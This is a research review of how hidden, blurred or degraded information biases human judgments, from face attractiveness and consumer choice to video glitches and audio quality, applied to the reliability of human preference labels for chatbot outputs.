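Faces are the best-studied case of people judging quality from incomplete pictures. *Humans judge faces in incomplete photographs as physically more attractive* (Orghian and Hidalgo, 2020) reports seven online experiments. In the first, 420 people rated the same 96 faces on scales from 1 to 10. Some saw the complete photographs, while others saw them blurred, shrunk to 50 pixels across, or cropped to the left third of the face. The table shows how each group's average ratings differed from those for the complete photographs. All the differences were statistically significant.

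| Photograph | Attractiveness | Warmth | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Blurred | +0.46 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| One-third of the face | +0.92 | +0.38 | +0.41 |

Blur made people look more attractive but slightly colder and less knowledgeable, so it did not simply make raters more generous. The groups also reported similar moods, which counts against the idea that guessing at hidden faces put raters in a better mood by being more fun.

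Orghian and Hidalgo worried that blurred and small photographs flatter faces because they hide pimples and wrinkles. For the second experiment, they divided each photograph into 400 squares and removed 150 at random, varying the selection between participants. This hides attractive details as readily as blemishes. Participants still rated the incomplete faces 2.9 points higher than complete ones on a 100-point scale. The effect was much larger for faces cropped to a third, which gained almost a full point on a 10-point scale. Hidden blemishes may well explain part of the benefit of blur, but they are less likely to explain the benefit of random gaps.

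The researchers then removed squares from pictures of dog faces, flowers and landscapes. Ratings fell by 4.0 points for the cuteness of dog faces and 3.8 points for the beauty of flowers. The 1.2-point drop for landscapes was not statistically significant. Orghian and Hidalgo suggest that people have a clear mental prototype of a human face but not of these other subjects.

The weighting formula is another possible explanation. Complete pictures of dogs averaged 71 points, flowers 67 and landscapes 56, so a pull toward the middle of the scale would lower the scores for dogs and flowers most. It may also be that holes simply make an attractive picture less attractive. Three categories aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

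### What people put in the gap

If people fill gaps with typical features, ratings of atypical faces should change most. Another 145 people rated how atypical each complete face was, and Orghian and Hidalgo used these ratings to divide the faces into a typical and an atypical group. Removing squares raised the attractiveness ratings of atypical faces by 5.4 points, from 39.6 to 45.0, and those of typical faces by 2.2 points, from 53.0 to 55.2.

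The scores of both groups rose, so the raters must have been filling in something better than average. A pull toward the average rating of 46 would have lowered the scores of the typical faces. The two changes fit the formula if w is about 0.76 and the expectation is about 62. Two averages will always fit some pair of values, so this fit illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. An expectation that high is plausible because a face with average features is more attractive than most real faces, so people who fill in typical features will imagine a better-than-average face.

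Kramer and Jones (2022), in *Incomplete faces are completed using a more average face*, tested this more directly. They showed 110 people the upper or lower half of a face and asked them to adjust the other half to match how they thought the person really looked. The adjustment ranged from 50% more distinctive than the real face to 50% closer to an average face, so random choices would have averaged 0%. People made the lower half 19% more average than it really was and the upper half 17%. In the formula, this corresponds to a w of a little over 0.8.

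Only the shape of the face changed in this experiment, so smoother skin can't explain the result. The shift was also larger for faces that other people had rated as less typical. A single fixed w would shift every face by the same percentage, so people seem to rely on the average more when a face is unusual. Kramer and Jones acknowledge that average shapes are also attractive, so their participants may have been imagining a more attractive face rather than a more average one.

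In Orghian and Hidalgo's last experiment, photographs of faces with missing squares scored 3.5 points higher than complete ones when upright, 0.3 higher when sideways and no higher when upside down. Inversion disrupts people's ability to process a face as a whole, so the researchers take this as a sign that filling in depends on that ability. However, inversion raised the complete faces' scores from 45 to 50, about the same as the inverted incomplete faces. It may already have hidden the features that lower a face's score, leaving little for the missing squares to hide.

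Another experiment set some participants' expectations by telling them that they would see only faces that other people had rated above average, or only faces rated below average. The formula predicts that this information will matter more when the face is incomplete. It did, but only slightly. Ratings in the "above average" group exceeded those in the "below average" group by 5.5 points for incomplete faces and 4.5 for complete ones.

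The formula fits the results less well for people who received no such information. The missing squares had their largest effect in this group, 7.1 points, compared with 3.0 in the group that expected attractive faces and 2.0 in the group that expected unattractive ones. Orghian and Hidalgo conclude that positive expectations are not the main cause. Their result is evidence against explaining the effect by a general hope that strangers will be good-looking, but people could still be filling in typical eyes and mouths without that hope.

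Sadr and Krowicki (2019), in *Face perception loves a challenge*, propose a different mechanism. Their participants ranked faces by attractiveness, which is closer to a preference label than a rating is. They ranked blurred, lower-contrast and half-covered faces well above clearer ones. Sadr and Krowicki suggest that removing detail can make a picture fit the viewer's mental template of a face more closely, and that people enjoy the close fit. On this account, viewers do not have to imagine the hidden part. The experiments on whole photographs can't easily separate this explanation from filling in, but the results with adjusted half-faces favor filling in, because the participants had to construct the missing half.

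Hiding detail does not always raise ratings. In *Beauty and cuteness in peripheral vision* (Kuraguchi and Ashida, 2015), 31 students gave about the same beauty and cuteness ratings to sharp faces and to faces blurred just enough to imitate peripheral vision. The blur was mild and there were only 10 faces, so the study could have missed a small effect.

Findings on face masks also conflict. Kramer and Jones review several studies in which masks raised the ratings of unattractive faces, and a few in which they also lowered the ratings of attractive ones. They warn that this apparent pull toward the average could be a statistical artifact, because faces that score very high or low on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next, with or without a mask.

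### Products with missing facts

People tend to fill in the missing parts of a photograph automatically. Consumer research covers a more deliberate judgment, in which a buyer may notice that a product description omits a fact. Buyers sometimes infer the missing value, sometimes think less of the product because of the omission, and sometimes ignore it.

In *Information integration in price-quality tradeoffs*, Levin, Johnson and Faraone asked people how satisfied they would expect to be with ground beef when they knew its price, its quality or both. When they knew only the price, some people seemed to infer quality from it, assuming that expensive beef was good and cheap beef was bad. Others seemed to assume the same quality whatever the price.

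People can make subtle inferences of this kind. In *Approximating rationality under incomplete information* (Jekel, Glöckner and colleagues, 2014), participants chose between two stocks using four experts' recommendations, one of which was missing. In one condition, the experts usually gave the two stocks opposite verdicts, so a favorable verdict on one meant that the missing verdict on the other was probably unfavorable. Participants used this clue when it was reliable, and otherwise relied more on how often the experts gave favorable verdicts overall.

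Other buyers rate a product lower when information about it is missing. In *More than Meets the Eye* (1985), people rated televisions less favorably the more information was missing. Jekel and colleagues cite several studies in which people assumed the worst when someone, such as a job applicant or a seller, seemed to be withholding a fact on purpose.

That suspicion can be rational. Suppose half of all laptops have good battery life, and sellers advertise the battery life of 90% of the good ones but only 30% of the others. Among laptops with no stated battery life, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%, are good. If the figure is missing because part of a web page failed to load, the share is still 50%. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives a general Bayesian version of this argument, in which an absence is more informative the less likely it was to occur by chance.

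Buyers can also fail to notice that information is missing. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people often form strong, confident opinions of a product from an incomplete description.

### When only one option reports a fact

When people compare two options, a fact may be available for one but not the other. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people to compare pairs of students and predict the difference in their college grades. Both students had a score on one measure, such as English skills, and each also had a score that the other lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for one and need to achieve success for the other. People gave more weight to the shared measure, probably because it was easier to compare,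 and warning them against this did not reduce the effect.

Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, found that this habit can make preferences circular. They described three portable computers by speed, memory and battery life, but left out a different feature for each computer. Buyers could therefore compare each pair on only one feature, which was different for every pair. In one version, buyers saw the battery life of both A (8 hours) and B (3 hours), but memory only for A and speed only for B.

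In the main experiment, 62% of people preferred A to B, 64% preferred B to C, and 79% preferred C to A. Each time, the majority chose the computer that was better on the shared fact. Majority preferences can be circular even when each person's preferences are consistent, so Kivetz and Simonson also had 94 people make all three choices. Of these, 28% chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as predicted, and only one person made the three opposite choices.

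In another study, 115 museum visitors explained similar choices in writing. They counted a missing fact against an option 20% of the time when that option was worse on the shared fact, the one given for both options, and 10% of the time when it was better. A person whose favorite health club had no stated driving time might write, "Usually driving time is not a problem for me." When the same club was worse on the shared fact, others treated the missing driving time as a serious concern. Kivetz and Simonson conclude that people form a tentative preference from the shared fact and then interpret the gaps to support it.

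The weighting formula would instead put the expected value in each blank, whichever option was ahead. Kivetz and Simonson tested the effect of doing that by printing values near the middle of the usual range in the blanks. The circle reversed direction, because the computer that was better on the shared fact was usually worse on the other two once the blanks were filled. People who saw the blanks therefore can't simply have been assuming average values.

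Raters can usually compare two chatbot answers at a glance on features such as length, tone and fluency. If only one answer gives a figure that the rater can check, this research suggests that the rater will give the figure too little weight and fluency too much. Neither experiment used AI outputs, but both made participants compare incomplete descriptions, so the analogy to preference labelling is closer than most.

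### When a gap helps an output and when it hurts

Hiding part of an output raises its rating if the hidden part is worse than what the rater imagines in its place, and lowers it if the hidden part is better. Partial views therefore tend to make excellent answers look worse and poor ones look better. As AI systems improve, raters whose expectations lag behind will undervalue the parts they can't see.

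But a typical part can be better than a typical whole, as with the faces. Suppose one line in every 500 of some kind of program contains a bug. A typical 2,000-line program then has four bugs, though most of its lines have none. A rater who reads 200 lines and assumes the rest are like them will usually imagine a program with no bugs. Missing sections would then make most programs look better, including fairly good ones, because faults are rare in any one place but common overall. The same could be true of a long report with a few invented citations, or a video with one impossible movement.

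How a rater should treat a gap also depends on its cause. The rater has some reason to mark an answer down if the chatbot could have cited a source and didn't, but doing so is a mistake if the rating website removed the links, because their absence is then not evidence about the answer. Raters often can't tell which happened. A project could tell them, or at least remove the same material from both outputs so that any penalty applies to both.

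The direction of the effect can also depend on what raters are asked. The same blur raised ratings of attractiveness but lowered ratings of warmth and knowledge. A single label for overall preference combines such judgments. If blur makes a generated portrait prettier but its expression harder to read, the label will depend on which the rater cares about more.

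## How presentation faults and a change of medium alter ratings

In most experiments, faults such as a half-second freeze in a video call or a cheap microphone that still picks up every word lower people's opinion of what they hear or of the person saying it. Unlike blur or missing squares in a picture, these faults remove almost no information.

### Glitches in video calls

In December 2025, Melanie Brucks, Jacqueline Rifkin and Jeff Johnson published ten studies of video-call glitches in *Nature*. According to Columbia Business School, where Brucks works, the researchers placed glitches of less than a second in natural pauses in speech, so viewers missed no words.

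Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025) reports that more than 3,000 people watched recorded job interviews in a simulated video call and were less likely to recommend hiring a candidate when the call had glitches. In another experiment, 497 people received health advice by video. After a smooth call, 77% had confidence in working with the adviser, compared with 61% after a glitchy one, a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations when the percentages are converted to z-scores. The researchers controlled which calls had glitches, so these results are good evidence that glitches lower ratings.

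The parole result is only a correlation. The researchers searched the transcripts of 472 online hearings for words that suggest a glitch. Prisoners received parole in 60% of the hearings without glitches and 48% of those with them, and the glitches may have caused all or only some of that gap. Columbia Business School describes the glitches as essentially random because everyone used the same institutional internet. Poorer prisoners are therefore unlikely to have had worse connections, but the hearings could still differ in other ways. A transcript reveals a glitch only if someone mentions it, which is more likely in a long hearing, and long hearings may be harder cases. Real glitches can also cut out words, so some prisoners may have lost part of their argument.

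Brucks and her coauthors attribute the harm to uncanniness, the eerie feeling that something almost human can produce. A video call creates an illusion of talking face to face, and a frozen or out-of-sync face breaks it. To test this explanation, the researchers asked people to rate how uncanny ten kinds of glitch felt. These ratings predicted hiring evaluations better than did how disruptive the glitches seemed or whether they affected picture or sound. Some freezes of less than a second felt more uncanny than freezes of several seconds. Glitches also did no harm when viewers were looking at a shared screen or slides, although ratings should have fallen there too if people simply disliked interruptions.

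Other research on faces fits this account. *Asynchrony enhances uncanniness in human, android, and virtual dynamic facial expressions* cites evidence that distorted faces seem more uncanny upright than upside down, which suggests that the effect depends on people's skill at reading faces. If so, glitches would lower ratings of AI-generated talking heads much more than ratings of charts or code.

In most of these experiments, each viewer judged one person. *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* (Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues, 2018) came closer to a preference label by showing each viewer four candidates, two in clear videos and two in videos with freezes, a distorting filter and static. Viewers rated the candidates in clear videos 6.9 out of 10 for hireability and the others 6.3. They rated both groups about equally likeable, so the faults did not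 lower every judgment. Across two experiments, 162 people gave their highest hireability rating only to candidates in clear videos or only to those in degraded videos. Of these people, 64% favored the candidates in clear videos, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Before the second experiment, Fiechter and colleagues warned viewers that video quality can affect assessments and asked them not to let it do so. The bias was about as large as in the first experiment.

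### Tinny voices

Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, changed only the sound of a voice. Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone* describes the design. More than 5,100 people each heard one short recording of a job applicant, a potential romantic partner or someone describing a car accident. The recording was either clear or tinny, like the sound from a poor computer microphone. The researchers had some listeners write down what they heard to check that they understood the words. Listeners rated speakers as less hireable, desirable, credible and intelligent when the recording was tinny, whether the voice was human or computer-generated.

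Barnstone (2025), in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, repeated the hiring experiments with 248 people and analyzed the answers of 217. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the clear and degraded averages in standard deviations. (It is a different measure from the d′ of signal detection theory.)

| Experiment | People | Judgment | d |
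|---|---|---|---|
| Fiechter and colleagues, poor video | 97 | Hireability | 0.42 |
| The same, after a warning | 96 | Hireability | 0.47 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, human voice | 600 | Hireability | 0.35 |
| The same, computer voice | 1,200 | Hireability | 0.43 |
| The same, computer voice | 1,200 | Intelligence | 0.20 |
| Barnstone, both voices | 217 | Hireability | 0.14 |
| The same | 217 | Intelligence | 0.07 |

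If a tinny sound lowers a rater's impression of a recording by 0.43 standard deviations, Thurstone's model predicts that the rater would prefer a clear recording to an otherwise equally good tinny one in about 62% of comparisons.

Neither effect in the replication was statistically significant, but the replication was too small to be conclusive. For hireability, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.41, which includes both zero and the original result for human voices. Barnstone excluded 18 people who reported understanding unusually little of the recording. Most of them had probably heard the tinny version, so excluding them may have made the measured effect smaller. The type of voice mattered far more than the microphone, with human voices scoring 74 out of 100 for hireability and computer voices 59.

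Related experiments mostly agree with the original finding. In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz played identical conference talks and radio interviews in high or low audio quality, and listeners thought less of both the research and the researcher when the sound was poor. *Can a noisy venue be bad for comedy?* reports that café noise made the same jokes seem less funny, whether people rated them or chose between them. However, *Modality-specific effects of processing fluency on cognitive judgments* reports that difficulty in processing material changed judgments of truth and intentions to buy only when the material was written, not spoken. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who was not involved in the microphone research, told Scientific American that real employers hear more spontaneous answers and weigh many other factors. People who rate AI outputs can also judge more than the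 sound, so the effect on their labels may be smaller.

### The same answers, read and heard

Broukhim and colleagues ran the closest test of these ideas on AI preference data, comparing written and spoken chatbot answers. Of the 94 raters, 48 read the answers and 46 heard a speech program read them in a neutral female voice. Each rater judged about 20 of the 100 pairs of answers, scoring both answers from 1 to 100 and then choosing a winner or a tie. Both groups received the two answers in each pair one after the other.

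Listeners were at least as consistent as readers. A single listener had a reliability of 0.31, compared with 0.24 for a single reader. The average of about nine listeners reached 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the readers' average. Neither difference was statistically significant. Spoken answers scored about 6 points higher overall, which would not change the winner if both answers in a pair gained equally. But when listeners declared a winner, their scores for the two answers differed by only 28 points on average, compared with 42 for readers. A developer who counted every gap below 30 points as a tie would therefore miss many of the listeners' real preferences.

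Longer answers scored higher in both media, but the same increase in length added 4.9 points for readers and only 3.5 for listeners. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that length is a less convenient sign of quality in audio because listeners can't skim an answer or see how long it is. The answer presented second scored about 2.6 points higher, with no clear difference between the media. Varying the order spreads this advantage evenly between the answers, but it makes individual raters disagree more.

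Listeners also rated the sound quality of each clip. When a listener rated the sound one standard deviation higher, the same listener's rating of the answer was 7.8 points higher, even though the instructions asked for separate judgments of sound and content. Poor sound may lower opinions of an answer, as the microphone experiments suggest. But all the clips used the same voice, and the researchers had replaced any with obvious faults, so some listeners may instead have rated the sound higher because they liked the answer.

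In some pairs of answers, the medium seems to have changed what raters paid attention to. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred an answer with three facts to an answer with one, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58. In another pair, one answer ended with an invented continuation of the conversation. Readers could skip it and barely lowered their scores, but listeners had to hear it, and they gave that answer 34 and the other 75. These were among the three largest disagreements in 100 pairs, so chance probably exaggerated them.

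### How much disagreement comes from noise

Readers and listeners agreed on the winner for 53 prompts and disagreed on 47. The medium may not have caused all the disagreements, because two groups of nine people would sometimes choose different winners even if both read the answers.

Reliability gives a rough estimate of how often this would happen. If both groups had the same underlying preferences, the correlation between their average ratings would be the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

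r = √(0.74 × 0.81) ≈ 0.77

If the differences between the two answers follow a bell curve, the groups would then choose the same winner with probability

P(same winner) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π ≈ 78%

On this estimate, random error would produce about 22 disagreements. But the estimate overstates how reliably the raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. The reliability figures cover all 200 answers, so they partly reflect agreement that some prompts received two good answers and others two bad ones.

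Broukhim and colleagues also ran a more direct check on 30 of the prompts by randomly splitting the raters in each medium into halves. The two halves chose the same winner only 54% of the time among readers and 56% among listeners. Readers disagreed with one another almost as often as they disagreed with listeners.

Each half had only four to six raters, and larger groups would agree more. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of raters, implies about 59% agreement between full groups of readers and listeners with identical preferences. Ratings of these 30 prompts were also less reliable than ratings of all 100. If readers and listeners differed only through random error, their agreement would therefore probably be between 59% and 78%. The observed agreement was 53%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is clearly below 78% but not clearly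 below 59%.

The ratings themselves provide better evidence that the medium had an effect. A statistical model fitted significantly better when it included a separate effect of the medium for each prompt. These effects on the gap between the two answers had a standard deviation of 13 points and roughly canceled out across all prompts. Winners also differed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only in light of the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others. Random error alone should produce at most 50% disagreement, although with 40 such prompts the excess could still be due to chance. The medium probably changed some winners, but many fewer than 47.

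### Ease of processing and misplaced blame

Psychologists often use processing fluency, or how easy something feels to take in, to explain why a fault in delivery changes opinions of the content. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list some of its sources, including high contrast, readable print, clear sound and a familiar accent. People tend to like things more, and to believe them more readily, when they are easy to process. On this account, static lowers an answer's rating because it makes listening feel difficult and unpleasant.

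People may also blame the speaker for a fault the speaker didn't cause. *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* reports that listeners rated speakers as less warm and competent when understanding them took more effort. The paper offers versions of both explanations. Effort may put listeners in a bad mood that they mistake for an opinion of the speaker, or listeners may think that the speaker can't or won't communicate clearly.

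The experiments don't clearly favor blame or uncanniness. The failed warning in the video interviews counts against blame if viewers accepted that the candidates weren't responsible, but Fiechter and colleagues note that viewers may have thought a well-prepared candidate would have tested the connection. Michigan Public's *Your glitchy video calls may make people mistrust you* (2025) reports that a quick joke about the bad connection partly restored trust after a glitch. Attributing the glitch to the connection should reduce blame, but the joke may also just make the speaker more likeable. Blame doesn't easily explain why glitches during screen sharing were harmless, since a presenter could be blamed for those too. For video of faces, uncanniness seems the better explanation.

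The two accounts also make different predictions about pairs in which both outputs have the same fault. In *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) argue that ease of processing affects judgment mainly when it differs from what a person expects or has just experienced. In one of their experiments, people judged statements in high-contrast print as more likely to be true than statements in low-contrast print, but only when the contrast differed from that of the preceding statements. On this view, if static makes two answers equally hard to follow, neither should gain an advantage.

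However, the same amount of static may interfere with some answers more than others. A dense answer full of unfamiliar names would suffer more than a simple one, so if raters favor answers that are easier to process, their ratings should shift toward simpler answers. Order could also matter. After a series of clear pairs, static in the first answer would surprise the rater, but they would expect it by the second, which might then be rated higher than usual.

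When two answers have the same static, misplaced blame should not change which one a rater prefers. The rater has good reason to blame the recording, and even a rater who blames the answers would penalize both equally. When only one answer has static, the contrast with the clear one makes the fault seem to belong to the answer itself. The rater is right to mark that answer down if the AI system generated the static, but not if the rating website introduced it, because that static is not evidence about the system.

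Preference labels alone may therefore not easily show whether raters mark answers down because degraded audio is harder to process or because they blame the answers for the fault. Scores could help if a few degraded pairs are mixed in with clear ones. If difficulty of processing lowers ratings, both answers in a degraded pair should score low, but if blame lowers them, scores should be nearly normal once raters realize that the recording is at fault.

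No one seems to have run that experiment on AI outputs, but one of Broukhim and colleagues' follow-up tests comes close. They had 17 people judge 30 of the pairs in a different computer voice, which scored 18.5 points lower on the 100-point scale for audio quality. Both answers in each pair used this voice, so neither had an advantage in sound. The reliability of a single listener was 0.15, compared with 0.29 for the original voice on the same prompts. At those levels, it would take about 20 listeners per pair to match the reliability that nine achieved with the original voice. The new voice was also slower and higher-pitched, and the sample was small, so poor sound may not fully explain the drop. But the result fits Thurstone's model, which predicts that adding equal noise to both outputs makes labels less reliable without biasing them toward either one.

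## Whether raters notice that information is missing

A rater reading a chatbot's answer may not be able to tell that it leaves out an important exception, whereas the listeners who judged answers in a poor computer voice could hear that it was poor. Rating forms often include a confidence score or a tie button, but these can reveal labels given on too little information only if raters notice that something is missing.

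### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

A rater is calibrated when their stated confidence matches their accuracy. For example, about 70% of the choices they make with 70% confidence are right. A rater has metacognitive sensitivity when they are more confident in their right choices than in their wrong ones. The table shows two hypothetical raters who each get 70 of 100 comparisons right.

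| Rater | Stated confidence | Comparisons | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 70% | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Omar | 99% | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Omar | 80% | 50 | 25 (50%) |

Grace is perfectly calibrated, but her scores don't help identify which 30 choices are wrong, and rescaling them wouldn't change that. Omar is overconfident, with an average confidence of 89.5%, yet keeping only the choices he was 99% sure of would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%. A project can also correct his overconfidence by checking some of his choices against gold labels. The value of weighting labels by confidence therefore depends mainly on sensitivity.

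A partial view can damage either property. If blur lowers Grace's accuracy to 60% and she still reports 70% confidence, she is no longer calibrated. If Omar can't tell which clips hide the decisive moment, he will be 99% sure of more of his wrong answers.

### Half of the arguments

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people notice that they have seen only part of the relevant information. They asked 1,261 people online to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether to merge it with another school or keep it separate. The 252 people in the control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for one side.

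People with about half the information felt just as well informed and just as competent to decide as the control group, and they were more confident in their recommendation (0.71 compared with 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). On average, they expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them. Their choices depended heavily on which half they had read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, and the one-sided articles moved that share by about 33 percentage points in either direction.

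Gehlbach and colleagues then gave half of the people in the one-sided groups the missing arguments. About two-thirds kept their original choice, but enough switched that the overall share recommending a merger returned to the control group's level. Their average confidence also fell, from 0.71 to 0.67. The researchers had predicted that people would stick to their first opinion. They suspect that people changed their minds easily because the school was fictional and they had no earlier opinion of it. Raters seldom have strong opinions about two anonymous answers either, so showing them the missing evidence may well correct their labels.

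The experiment can't measure calibration, because there was no right answer about the school, but it shows that people's confidence did not fall when they had less information. The increase in confidence is reasonable for a reader who thinks the article is complete. If each argument doubles the odds in favor of its side, three unopposed arguments give odds of 8 to 1, while three on each side cancel out. The readers mistakenly assumed that the arguments they saw were a fair sample.

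Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no way of knowing about the missing arguments. Raters are often in the same position, so the result matters for labeling even if some readers find it obvious. A rater who sees only the evidence for one answer may be more confident than a rater who sees all the evidence, so a project that discards low-confidence labels could discard the better-informed ones.

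### Confidence when the view is poor

In perception experiments, people with a poor view are sometimes less confident than they should be. They are also usually less confident that something is absent than that it is present, even when they are right. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) explains why. A glimpse of a malformed hand is direct evidence of a fault, but a rater who sees no fault has to judge whether they would have noticed one, which requires knowing how good their view was.

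When experimenters degrade the picture, observers can't easily tell how visible a target would have been on a given trial. Their confidence is then lower for "absent" answers than for "present" ones, and it is also less informative about whether they are right. When experimenters distract observers instead, the difference between the two kinds of answer shrinks or reverses. Mazor suggests that people can monitor their own attention better than the quality of the signal. If so, a rater who skimmed an answer and found no errors has some idea how weak that evidence is, while a rater watching a compressed video may not know what the compression removed. But the observers in the earlier attention experiments seem not to have allowed enough for their inattention.

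In one of Mazor's examples, a shopper who can't smell durian, a pungent fruit, sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose works before concluding that the store has no durian. A rating project could run a similar check by planting known faults in some outputs. If raters miss the planted faults at a certain resolution, their reports of "no fault" at that resolution are weak evidence that the outputs have none.

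People can also trust a poor view less than they should. In *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021) briefly showed 15 students two striped patches, one where they were looking and one far to the side. The students judged which way each patch tilted, then said which of their two judgments was more likely to be right. They trusted the two equally only when their accuracy was higher in the periphery by about 2 z-score units, roughly the difference between guessing and being right 98% of the time. But at both locations they were more accurate on the judgments they trusted more, so they still had metacognitive sensitivity.

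In a second experiment, with eight observers, sensitivity was lowest for peripheral patches that they had to compare with central ones. This is weak evidence that raters may find it harder to assess their own reliability when one output is clear and the other is degraded.

These results seem to contradict the finding that people report too many gratings in the periphery. Toscani and colleagues suggest that attention may explain the difference, because their observers always knew where each patch would appear. The studies also measured different things, since someone can report a grating too readily and still have little confidence in that answer.

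People trust what they see in the blind spot, even though it contains no information from the eye. Each eye has a small region with no light receptors, and the brain fills in the gap from the surroundings. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) showed people two striped discs and asked which was continuous, meaning that it had no small patch of stripes running the other way in its center. In the critical trials, the center of one disc fell in the blind spot and both discs looked continuous. The sensible choice was the disc outside the blind spot, since only the other could be hiding a patch, but people tended to choose the disc in the blind spot.

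People favored the disc in the blind spot by about 15% in the first experiment and 13% in the next two. When asked to choose the disc with the patch, they reversed their preference, so they were not simply drawn to one location. Part of the effect may come from a preference for that side of the visual field, because people also favored discs just outside the blind spot, though less strongly.

### Whether the gap is visible

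*Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* (Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz, 2026) proposes that people lose confidence when they can see that something is missing. In its clearest experiment, 55 people saw lines whose middle section either continued straight or turned by 90 degrees. Some lines were complete, while others had a gap in the middle, a disc covering the middle section, or an arrangement that created an illusory line. Only the complete lines showed which way the middle section ran.

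When a disc covered the middle of a line, people usually filled in the missing part and said that the line continued. But when they compared a complete line with an incomplete one, they were more confident about the complete line over 90% of the time. They had no preference between lines with an open gap and lines with a hidden or illusory middle.

Baykan and colleagues contrast this with cases in which people don't notice the loss. In their earlier work on hearing, listeners were as confident about a tone partly masked by noise as about one they had heard in full. In another team's experiment, people estimated how many objects were in a scene partly hidden by a screen. They underestimated the number behind the screen but were about as confident as when nothing was hidden. They could see the screen but apparently didn't consider what else might be behind it.

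This explanation fits the school experiment too, but it rests mostly on comparisons between studies with different tasks. None of these experiments kept the missing information the same and changed only whether people noticed it was missing. Accuracy was also much lower for the incomplete lines, which could reduce confidence by itself. In another experiment, covering the middle of a line lowered confidence only slightly and did not affect accuracy.

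If the explanation is right, raters should be least confident about losses that are obvious but sometimes minor, such as an answer that stops mid-sentence. They should be too confident when an output looks complete, as the video of the robot hand did. Noticing a gap also doesn't guarantee a better label. People could see the missing squares in the photographs of faces, but they still rated those faces as more attractive.

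### What raters do with ties and "cannot tell"

A tie can mean that two outputs are equally good, or that the rater couldn't judge them. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Arena, 30–40% of which were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the very easiest questions than on others, and harder questions showed no clear increase. If voters chose draws when they couldn't judge, draws should be more common on hard questions. However, an AI model rated the difficulty, and a question that is hard for a chatbot may still have an answer that is easy to judge.

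Draws were also a weak sign that two models were equally good. They were only slightly less common between the most unequal models, and rating systems predicted votes 1–3% better, in relative terms, when they ignored draws. How a project treats ties can greatly affect its labeling budget. In one calculation in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), detecting a difference took 186 labels when ties were dropped and 300 when each tie counted as half a vote for each side.

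Arena also has a "both are bad" button, but its meaning has changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes in 2024 stayed flat. The button seems to measure voters' standards, and it doesn't record whether they had enough information.

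None of the four Arena buttons that Chen and colleagues describe means "cannot tell". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a form with a single button for "both bad / cannot judge", so that label could mean either that the rater was confident both answers were bad or that the rater couldn't judge them. The instructions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reserve "neither response is valid" for answers with egregious faults, so that option doesn't cover a rater who can't check two plausible answers.

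People who can decline to answer do so more often on difficult items, but not nearly often enough to avoid most mistakes. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), ten freelance workers sorted 3,000 consumer complaints into categories and could leave any of them blank. Their accuracy was about 78%. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) reports that they labelled 97.2% of the tenth of complaints that a classifier was most certain about, and 82.7% of the tenth it was least certain about. Individual workers labelled between about 75% and 97%, which may partly reflect differences in how sure they had to be before answering.

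Confidence scores have a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people chose which of two stories was more similar to a reference story and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that both were equally similar. Nobody chose 1. When an AI judge was most confident, it agreed with people 97% of the time if they were also most confident and 67% of the time if their confidence was low. This suggests that people were somewhat able to tell when their choices were right, but agreement with an AI judge is not a measure of accuracy, and the pattern did not hold when the AI judge was less confident.

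Reading behavior may reveal gaps that raters don't report. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of chatbot answers so that raters had to move a mouse over the words to read them. The 300 raters tended to skip the ends of answers. Those who reread an answer agreed more with other raters, while longer reading times were associated with less agreement. Having to uncover the words may have encouraged skipping, so raters might read more of an ordinary page.

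Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. They recommend repeating or rewording questions to find people who answer without having a real preference. These checks would not catch a rater who misses the same hidden fact every time.

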